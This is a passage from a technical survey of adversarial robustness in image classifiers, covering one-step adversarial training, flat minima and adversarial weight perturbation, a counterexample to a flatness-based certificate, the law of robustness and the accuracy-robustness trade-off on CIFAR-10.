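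The table shows accuracy under the strong sparse attacks after one-step training. The TRADES columns include both changes and use the network's prediction on the clean image as the soft label. In the last column, the training attack also maximises the TRADES divergence instead of cross-entropy. The noise is the random perturbation from N-FGSM.

| Added to training | Adversarial loss | Trade-off loss | TRADES | TRADES with matching attack |
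|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| Noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Soft labels from past predictions | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

The best one-step result, 63.0%, was close to the 65.5% reached with a twenty-step attack and the same additions, and training took 50 minutes instead of more than five hours.

Smoother gradients don't seem to explain most of this gain. The trade-off loss, which is meant to reduce the jumps, reached only 2.6% accuracy by itself. It added one point when combined with soft labels, and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when training also used noise. Changing the training attack to match TRADES added 24.4 points without changing the loss that the weights minimise, probably because it produced better adversarial examples. Soft labels helped much more than the trade-off loss, but they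 are a common way to reduce overfitting. They also raised accuracy from 36.2% to 55.5% in twenty-step training, so their benefit isn't limited to repairing the collapse of one-step training.

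## Do flatter minima in the weights mean better robustness on new data?

A network can resist most attacks on its training images and still fail against attacks on new images. The weights that training finds are rarely the best ones for test images. If the best weights are nearby, a flat minimum should help because the test loss stays low at the trained weights. Suppose the training loss in one weight is $\tfrac a2(\theta-\theta_0)^2$ and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1 along $\theta$. At $\theta_0$ the test loss is 0.5 if the curvature $a$ is 100, but 0.005 if $a$ is 1.

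Measurements on adversarially trained networks mostly fit this argument. The evidence is much weaker for another claim some researchers make, that flatness in the weights limits how far the loss can rise when an attacker changes the image. A published proof of that claim contains an error.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter identified robust overfitting as a general problem of adversarial training in 2020. Their remedy was early stopping, which means using the training checkpoint that was most robust on held-out images.

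The effect is large. In the same year, Wu, Xia and Wang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. The model finished with 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points, while the gap in clean accuracy under ordinary training is below ten. Robust test accuracy had peaked at pass 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate.

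*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that the adversarial loss overfits more than robust accuracy does. The loss on test images climbed to around 4, above the 2.30 of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. Most of the excess came from images that the network got wrong, where the loss can keep rising without lowering accuracy further. However, the loss also rose on test images that the network classified correctly.

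### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along random directions in weight space and generated new attacks for every set of shifted weights. Earlier teams had reused attacks made for the original weights and found no clear link between flatness and generalisation. With new attacks, the loss surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked, then sharpened as the gap between training and test robust accuracy grew. Across five training methods, a flatter surface also went with a smaller gap.

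A network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy and still not be robust. For example, a network that predicts the same class for every image has almost no gap, because it does about equally badly on both sets. The early-stopped network had the flattest surface of the five and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because it had reached only about 60% on training images.

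The team then trained for flatness directly, with a method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Its objective contains two nested maximisations:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\,\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,\theta+v).$$

In each layer, the change $v$ to the weights may be at most γ times as large as the weights themselves, with γ around 0.005 or 0.01. Each image gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all the images share one $v$, so we can't swap the two maximisations. Suppose two images have losses $1+v$ and $1-v$, with $v$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The average loss is 1 for any shared $v$, but choosing $v$ separately for each image would raise it to 1.1.

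One training step works as follows.

1. Attack each image in the batch with ten-step PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's adversarial loss in the weights, and move the weights *uphill* along it, within the limit γ.
3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights, using the same attacked images.
4. Undo the move and apply this second gradient to the original weights.

The extra work adds about 8% to training time. The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 under twenty-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, at the best point in training and at the end.

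| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training, best → end | With AWP, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% → 44.5% | 59.1% → 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% → 44.4% | 55.4% → 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% → 20.8% | 30.7% → 30.3% |

At the end of training on CIFAR-10, AWP was 10.3 points ahead. Early stopping alone would have recovered 8.4 of those points, so AWP mostly prevents a loss that practitioners already knew how to avoid. But it also raised the best accuracy by 2.6 points, which weight decay and two ways of altering training images, mixup and cutout, did not.

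On WideResNets, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points with ordinary adversarial training and by 3.1 with TRADES. The gain was only 0.5 points for a method that already trained on extra unlabelled images. Each accuracy comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test images, so the accuracies with and without AWP are both slightly optimistic.

Random changes to the weights worked much less well. They had to be about 60% as large as the weights to flatten the surface, and at that size they also lowered robust accuracy on the training images. AWP had the same problem when γ was too large. At γ = 0.02, the surface was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust test accuracy fell.

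Wu's team justified AWP with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average test error of randomly perturbed networks. One of its terms is the average rise in loss under random weight changes, so the worst-case rise that AWP targets is an upper limit on that term. But the bound is almost uninformative for networks the size of a ResNet-18. With about 11 million weights, 50,000 training images and random changes half as large as the weights, another of its terms is about 84, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

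### How strong is the correlation?

Stutz and colleagues replaced the plots with numbers. Let $\mathcal L(\theta)$ be the adversarial loss on test images, with new attacks for every set of weights. Their two measures are

$$\mathbb E_v\big[\mathcal L(\theta+v)\big]-\mathcal L(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_v\,\mathcal L(\theta+v)-\mathcal L(\theta).$$

The average-case measure uses ten random changes to the weights, each up to half as large as the weights in every layer. The worst-case measure uses PGD to search for the most harmful change, but limits its size to 0.075% of the weights' size because the loss rises quickly in that direction. Subtracting $\mathcal L(\theta)$ stops a network with a uniformly high loss from counting as sharp.

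They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with about twenty variants of adversarial training, and repeated many of them with other settings. The table shows a selection. The flatness figures are for networks at the end of training, and lower figures mean flatter minima.

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy, end | AutoAttack accuracy, early stopping | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
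| Ordinary adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| EntropySGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 46.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |

Across all the team's models, adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. This counts somewhat against the idea that worst-case changes to the weights matter most, though the team noted that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to how large a change is allowed. Within a single training run, both measures worsened as the network overfitted.

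The 0.85 figure is for the loss, and overconfidence could account for part of it. A network that is very confident in its mistakes has a high adversarial loss, and that loss can also change a lot when the weights move. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident, nearly halved the average-case rise but improved robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The early-stopping results in the table also weaken the case that flatness causes robustness. EntropySGD ended in the flattest minimum in the table, but with early stopping it was less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Most of the other methods were within two points of ordinary adversarial training when both were stopped early. Flatness at the end of training therefore seems to reflect how badly a network overfitted more than how robust the method can make it.

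Plots of the loss were less reliable than the measurements. Training with smaller batches or with the Adam optimiser improved robustness, but the plotted minima looked less flat along random directions. The minimum found with AWP looked flat along random directions and particularly sharp along adversarial ones, although its measured worst-case rise in loss was less than half that of ordinary adversarial training.

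Weight averaging gave the best early-stopped result without extra data, but it didn't flatten the final minimum. It keeps a running average of the weights beside the network in training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, feed the average back into training instead. After pass $n$ through the data, they replace the weights with

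$$\lambda\,\theta_{\text{previous}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{current}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{n+1}{n+10},$$

and continue from there. The old weights count for 18% after the first pass and 93% after the 120th, so late in training each pass can move the network only slightly.

Interpolation combined with a new penalty on changes in the logits raised a ResNet-18's best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.3% to 48.8%, and reduced the drop from best to final accuracy from 5.0 points to 0.8. Interpolation alone raised a WideResNet's accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100. The team attributes the gains to steadier decision boundaries. Its theorem shows only that interpolated networks stay closer to their predecessors, which doesn't establish that they are in flatter minima.

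### The same network with sharp or flat weights

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 to using flatness to predict generalisation, because a sharp minimum may also generalise well. Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten multiplies its output by ten, so multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes no prediction. This rescaling does change the Hessian, as with the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the earlier two-layer example with loss $(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$. Rescaling can therefore make almost any minimum look extremely sharp without affecting how well the network generalises.

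The problem also occurs in trained networks. Stutz and colleagues doubled the scale of a network's weights without changing its function, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505. Halving the scale raised it to 7,936. They also found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness across models. Their own flatness measures avoid the problem because the permitted weight changes scale with each layer's weights.

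Petzka and colleagues offered another reply in 2021, a measure called relative flatness. Its simplified form multiplies the squared norm of one layer's weights by the trace of the Hessian with respect to those weights. In the two-layer example, the second derivative in $\theta_2$ is $2\theta_1^2$, and multiplying it by $\theta_2^2$ gives 2 for both sets of weights.

For a network's last layer there is a simple formula. Let $h$ be the vector of features that enters the layer, $W$ its weight matrix with one row per class, and $p$ the class probabilities. With cross-entropy, the measure at one image is

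$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, call κ relative sharpness because it is small when the loss is flat. They point out that this simplified form still changes when someone rescales individual neurons. For example, with features (1, 1) and weights (1, 1), the product of their squared norms is 4. Multiplying the first feature by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the output unchanged but raises the product to about 102.

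The formula also doesn't contain the correct label, so a network that gives one class a probability of 0.999 has a low κ whether that class is right or wrong.

### Adversarial examples in flat regions

Walter and colleagues tracked sharpness (κ) during ten-step PGD attacks on four kinds of ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose for about the first three steps, as the attack pushed each image towards another class, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the images into regions where the network was confidently wrong, which the team named "uncanny valleys".

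Adversarial training moved these flat regions further away. For networks trained with budgets above 5/255, a 20-step attack with a budget of 12/255 ended in sharp regions. A stronger attack, with 50 steps and a budget of 24/255, still found flat regions for some adversarially trained networks. So a flat loss at an image is not evidence that the image is clean or that the prediction is right.

### From a weight change to an image change

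Flatness in the weights should have some link to robustness to input changes, because a linear layer multiplies its input by its weights. Changing the input by 1% therefore has the same effect as some 1% change to the weights. If the loss barely changes under any small weight change, it should barely change under a small input change either.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extended this argument to deep networks. Their conclusion is that flatness guarantees robustness near an image but not further away. They apply the linear argument to the last layer and treat everything before it as a feature extractor with Lipschitz constant $L$. If the features at an image have length at least $r$, moving the image by a distance $d$ changes them by a fraction

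$$\Delta\le\frac{Ld}{r}.$$

The new features equal $h+\Delta Ah$, where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix. The logits are then

$$W(h+\Delta Ah)=(W+\Delta WA)\,h,$$

so the attack on the image has the same effect as a change to the last layer of relative size Δ. A Taylor expansion in the weights limits the rise in loss to three terms. A slope term is proportional to Δ, a curvature term equals $\tfrac12\kappa\Delta^2$, and a remainder is proportional to Δ³. The certificate drops the slope term, because the gradient is zero at a minimum. It then gives the largest distance at which the other two terms stay within a chosen tolerance.

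Walter and colleagues didn't intend the bound to be tight. They also argue that a network needs sharp curvature away from the data to stay robust at longer distances, which is consistent with the results of their attacks.

### A counterexample with three points

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, preprint, September 2026) shows that the missing slope term makes the certificate invalid. Training minimises the *average* loss, so the average gradient is zero at a minimum, but the gradients for individual images can be large if they cancel. They cannot all be zero here, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's probability approaches 1.

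His counterexample has one input feature and three training points, all at $x=1$. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The weight for class 0 is zero and the weight for class 1 is β, so the probability of class 1 at $x=1$ is $p=1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. The average loss is

$$\tfrac23\log(1+e^{-\beta})+\tfrac13\log(1+e^{\beta}).$$

Its minimum is at $p=\tfrac23$, or β = log 2 ≈ 0.693. The gradient in β is −⅓ for each of the two points with label 1 and ⅔ for the point with label 0, so the three gradients sum to zero although none is zero.

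Now move one of the points with label 1 from 1 to 0.99. Its loss rises from 0.40547 to 0.40778, an increase of 0.00232. For the certificate, $\|W\|^2=0.480$ and $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)=\tfrac49$, so κ = 0.214. With $d=0.01$, $L=1$ and $r=0.99$, the curvature term is

$$\frac{0.214\times0.01^2}{2\times0.99^2}\approx0.0000109.$$

The cubic term adds less than 0.0000001. The true increase is over 210 times the supposed maximum.

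The error also makes the certified distance too large. For a tolerance of 0.0001, every move of up to 0.0299 is certified as safe, but the loss exceeds the tolerance after a move of 0.00043. The network still predicts class 1 for any positive $x$, so the counterexample refutes the claimed limit on the loss but doesn't show a wrong label inside a certified radius. Opazo's paper is recent, but anyone can check this calculation by hand.

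The failure affects the "local" half of the conclusion by Walter's team. The slope term scales with the size of the perturbation and the curvature term with its square, so the slope term dominates at the short distances where flatness was supposed to give a guarantee.

### The missing term in trained networks

Three identical points with conflicting labels are not a typical dataset, so Opazo also tested five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images each. He shifted each image's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest and compared the increase in loss with the certificate's curvature term.

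| Shift, relative to the features | Cases where the loss rose by more than the curvature term | Slope term ÷ curvature term, median | Repaired bound ÷ true rise, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

For a loss tolerance of 0.1, a radius based on curvature alone was too large in 24% of cases. These tests leave out the certificate's cubic term and use test images, where gradients are probably larger than on training images. The tests show that the slope is too large to ignore in practice, but they don't measure how often the full certificate fails.

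The last column refers to a corrected bound. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss in the features and $D$ the largest distance between any two rows of $W$. For any feature change $u$, the loss rises by at most

$$\|g\|\,\|u\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|u\|^2.$$

Like the earlier bound on the loss around an image, this one has a slope term and a curvature term. The softmax limits the curvature to at most $D^2/4$ everywhere in feature space. In the three-point example, the slope is 0.231 and $D$ is 0.693, so a move of 0.01 can raise the loss by at most 0.0023165. The actual rise is 0.0023158.

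The corrected bound does not contain κ, so it no longer depends on flatness at the trained weights. It also covers only changes to the features. Extending it to changes in pixels requires a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network, and for ordinary deep networks this usually makes the guarantee very loose.

Opazo also found that κ can change when the model's predictions don't. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes $\|W\|$. In the three-point example, changing the weights from (0, 0.693) to (10, 10.693) multiplies κ by 446. A bound that uses κ can therefore become arbitrarily loose. Subtracting the average row from every row fixes this, and the correction is small in ordinary trained ResNets.

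Flatness still carries some information about slope. With two classes, the slope in the features is $D(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, so a network that is confident and right has both a small κ and a gentle slope. But if $p_y$ falls from 0.999 to 0.001, the confidence factor in κ stays at 0.002 while the slope becomes 999 times as steep. Low sharpness is therefore reassuring only if we already know the prediction is right, and then only close to the image.

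### Flatness without training attacks

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser that looks for flat minima of the ordinary loss. Like AWP, it shifts the weights to increase the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original weights, but it uses clean images. If flat minima protected against input changes, SAM alone should give some robustness.

Walter and colleagues cite two earlier papers for the claim that flatter minima improve robustness on new data, but give no perturbation budgets or accuracies. One of the two is the AWP paper, whose main experiments all trained on attacked images. The claim is too vague to suggest that SAM could replace adversarial training at a budget such as 8/255. There is also reason to expect only limited protection from SAM, because an attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image, which corresponds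 to a different weight change for every image, whereas SAM protects the average loss against a single weight change shared by all images.

The theory of data augmentation in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) has the same gap. Yoo and Yoon prove that some change to the weights has the same effect on the output as a small change to the input, and they bound the size of the weight change by a ratio of singular values. They then argue that augmentation leads to flatter minima if it can produce every image within some distance of the original. On CIFAR-100, AugMix, which blends altered copies of an image, often produces images close to the original, while two methods that change an image's style almost never do.

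Their flatness theorem assumes zero loss on all the augmented data and shows only that the least flat solution gets no sharper. Random augmentation also rarely finds the harmful directions that an attack does. In experiments by Stutz's team, AutoAugment raised final robust accuracy from 37.2% to 46.0%, but the models were also adversarially trained. With early stopping, the gain was only 1.1 points, so AutoAugment mainly prevented overfitting.

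The learning rate may also connect weight space and input space. Along a direction with curvature $a$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$. If $\eta a$ exceeds 2, the distance grows, so training with a learning rate of 0.1 can't settle where the curvature is above 20. Larger learning rates therefore favour flatter minima. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that larger learning rates also lower the largest eigenvalue of the *input* Hessian.

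The proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that the loss has second derivatives everywhere, which rules out ReLU networks. It also assumes that the size of each layer's inputs, relative to the size of its weights and its sensitivity to the image, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. If a larger learning rate made the layers more sensitive, flatter minima would no longer imply lower input curvature.

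Mehrpanah and colleagues wanted to stabilise attribution maps, which score how much each pixel influenced a prediction. A stable map doesn't imply a stable prediction. If the loss is a steep linear function of the input, its gradient is the same everywhere and the map never changes, but a tiny perturbation can still change the predicted class.

Kanai and colleagues proposed that flatness in the weights conflicts with smoothness in the input, which would count against the idea that one leads to the other. According to Walter and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Kanai's team blames that conflict for worse performance. The AWP results suggest that any such conflict is manageable, because flattening the weights added more robustness to TRADES, which already penalises changes in the output around each image, than to ordinary adversarial training. But Wu and colleagues didn't measure the input curvature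 of those networks, so their results don't show whether the loss became smoother in both spaces.

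## How smooth can an accurate classifier be?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly, and an adversarially trained one 83.5%. If a smooth classifier must lose those ten points, no better training method can recover them. Yang's team argued that a classifier can be smooth without losing accuracy on the usual image datasets, because images of different classes lie far enough apart for a smooth function to separate them.

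### A smooth classifier built from distances

Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\ \text{class } i)}{r},$$

where the numerator is the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of the class. The classifier picks the class with the smallest $f_i$.

Moving the input by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that much, so each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. For an input from class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_i$ is at least 2. A perturbation shorter than $r$ keeps $f_y$ below 1 and the others above 1, so the prediction stays correct. For example, suppose the input is a single pixel, with class A at 0.2 and class B at 0.6, so that $r=0.2$. If an attacker moves the pixel from 0.2 to 0.35, $f_A$ becomes 0.75 and $f_B$ becomes 1.25, so the classifier still predicts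 A.

Yang's team then measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. The table gives the smallest L∞ distance between two images with different labels.

| Dataset | Between test and training images | Between training images | Usual budget | Smaller distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
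| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

The argument requires a distance of twice the budget, and the distance in every dataset is at least three times the budget. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, or 27 pixel levels, compared with the usual budget of eight. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

### Why existence is not enough

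The construction uses the distance to every possible member of a class, but a trainer has only a sample. Replacing each class with its training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier. The table doesn't show that this classifier would be accurate, because although every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from the training images of other classes, it may be even further from those of its own class.

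A standard network can represent a suitable function. Yang's team trained a WideResNet with access to the CIFAR-10 test set, and it classified 100% of those images correctly and 99.99% under attack. Because of that access, the result doesn't measure accuracy on new images, but it shows that neither the architecture nor the optimiser prevents a robust fit. The difficulty is generalisation, and *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data (2020)* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. For one family of separated distributions, the number of examples needed for an accurate linear classifier doesn't depend on the input dimension, while the number needed for a robust one grows at least linearly with it.

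The comparison of training methods supports the same conclusion. The table adds clean accuracy and generalisation gaps to the CIFAR-10 Lipschitz constants reported earlier. Each gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points, and the robust gap uses accuracy under ten-step PGD. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, switches off random units during training.

| Training | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Clean test accuracy | Clean gap | Robust gap |
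|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7% | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Local linearity penalty | 94.7 | 91.4% | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 14.5 | 42.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 8.1 | 84.7% | 11.9 | 26.5 |

The ordinary network has no robust gap only because it misclassifies every attacked image in both sets. The adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly, so its smoothness didn't stop it from fitting them, and it lost accuracy only on new images. Accuracy also doesn't fall steadily as the constant falls. Raising β from 1 to 6 halved the constant and lowered accuracy by half a point. Adding dropout then lowered the constant further and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without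 hurting clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, dropout improved clean accuracy by 1.7 points but made the network slightly less smooth and slightly less robust. These are single runs, and they support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion. Current methods lose some accuracy unnecessarily, but the experiments don't show that all ten points are recoverable.

### The law of robustness

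A smooth function that fits the data may also need a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy labels closely. Let the model have $p$ parameters and the data consist of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the average variance that remains in the label once the input is known. With high probability, every model whose mean squared training error is below $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\tau$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

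$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting $n$ labels generally takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$ takes about $nd$.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The labels must contain noise, since otherwise a small, smooth model might fit them perfectly. The parameters must have bounded size, and small changes to them must change the output only slightly. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any Lipschitz function of them stays close to its average:

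$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant and $c$ is a constant of the distribution. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 have this property. With $c=L=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, the chance that $f$ is 0.1 or more from its average is below one in two million.

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips between −1 and 1.

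1. Take one fixed function. Its average can't be close to both labels, so for one of them the function must be at least 1 away from its average.
2. By isoperimetry, the chance of this at a single point is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, leaving out constants.
3. A perfect fit requires it at about half of the $n$ independent points, so the chance of a fit is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
4. Rounding the $p$ parameters to a fine grid leaves about $e^p$ different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

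The limit is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart, so we can place a smooth bump at each training point, with that point's label as its height. The sum of these bumps fits all the training data with a modest slope and needs about $n(d+1)$ parameters. But it returns zero for nearly every new input, so it is another smooth fit that is useless for prediction.

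The fourth step fails without a limit on the size of the parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, offers a proof that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks even with unbounded weights, up to a logarithmic factor. He counts the functions themselves instead of rounding the weights. Kinks along different hyperplanes can't cancel each other out, so the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can't jump by more than $2L$ at any kink, however large the weights are. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the law from squared error to Bregman divergence losses.

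### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000, $d$ is 3,072 and $p$ is about 11 million, so $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 3.7. This value is not a predicted lower bound on a ResNet-18's Lipschitz constant.

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, and it assumes inputs with a length of about 1 and outputs between −1 and 1, so its units don't match pixels and logits. CIFAR-10 labels also contain little noise, which keeps the factor $\tau/\sigma$ small because it can't exceed $\sigma$. Above all, photographs are not random points on a sphere. They probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would hold with this smaller effective dimension in place of $d$. With an effective dimension of 40, the figure falls from 3.7 to 0.43, which adds no constraint because a function that takes the values −1 and 1 on a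 sphere of radius 1 already needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

The same uncertainty affects their best-known extrapolation, which they called "highly speculative". They estimated that a good robust ImageNet model would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than the robust networks of 2021. That estimate assumes ImageNet has an effective dimension of roughly a thousand or more. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for that dimension, in which case the model would need about 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed.

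Without isoperimetry, the law is much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry (2022)* concludes that a number of parameters proportional to $n$, rather than $nd$, may be enough for general data. For arbitrary distributions, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $n^{1/d}$, and $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggested stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and noted that early stopping was already known to reduce robust overfitting. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, tried to connect the law to robust overfitting. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, a model's training error is 0.04, and an attack can change its output by at most 0.1. The error under attack on training data is then at most $(\sqrt{0.04}+0.1)^2=0.09$. On new data, no model can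 have an expected error below 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. But the same argument gives a gap of at least 0.21 with no attack, so it shows that fitting noise causes overfitting but doesn't explain why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues took the opposite view from Yang's team in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

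With $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of 10,000 of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta=0.06$ can shift each weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average then has the right sign 0.1% of the time. This attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

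Combining the features cleverly doesn't help. An attacked example whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such clean examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of them right. It therefore gets at least four fifths of the matching attacked examples wrong, and its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%.

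Yang's team replied that the two classes overlap in this task, whereas real image classes are well separated compared with the usual attack budgets. Both theorems are correct, but the measured separations can't settle which one describes photographs, because in high dimensions a sample can look well separated when the distribution it came from is not. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from the task above. In each weak feature, two examples of opposite classes would differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With 10,000 features, even the closest such pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of them. That is over 60 times the attack budget, so the data would easily pass the separation test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in this task. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy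 and robustness on the whole distribution.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy? (2018)* compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones had smaller adversarial distances. Its fitted curve falls from an L∞ distance of about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. This correlation among existing networks doesn't show what better training could achieve. Tsipras's team found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training data was scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. This suggests that the drop in accuracy isn't due only to a lack of data, at least up to the size of those datasets.

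With much more data and computation, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the public leaderboard now has 93.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as the ordinary network in Yang's comparison. Most of the ten-point loss from 2020 was therefore avoidable, though ordinary networks have improved as well. Accuracy and robustness probably still conflict somewhat at the usual perturbation budget, since viewers in the study by Bartoldson's team judged that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

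### Do larger networks become smoother?

Larger networks can be both smoother and more accurate. Yang's team trained a small and a larger convolutional network on MNIST using TRADES with β = 6. The small network had a Lipschitz constant of 2.9 and clean accuracy of 97.5%, while the larger one had a constant of 1.4 and clean accuracy of 99.6%. The larger network also had a lower constant with ordinary training, 23.1 compared with 67.3. The networks differ in depth as well as size, so the number of parameters may not explain the whole difference.

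von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, tested this more systematically. Because rescaling the logits changes their Lipschitz constant, the team instead used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under assumptions like those of Bubeck and Sellke, they proved that a classifier that fits noisy labels can have an average distance of at most the order of $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, apart from a term that shrinks as $d$ grows. Keeping the boundary far from the data again takes about $nd$ parameters.

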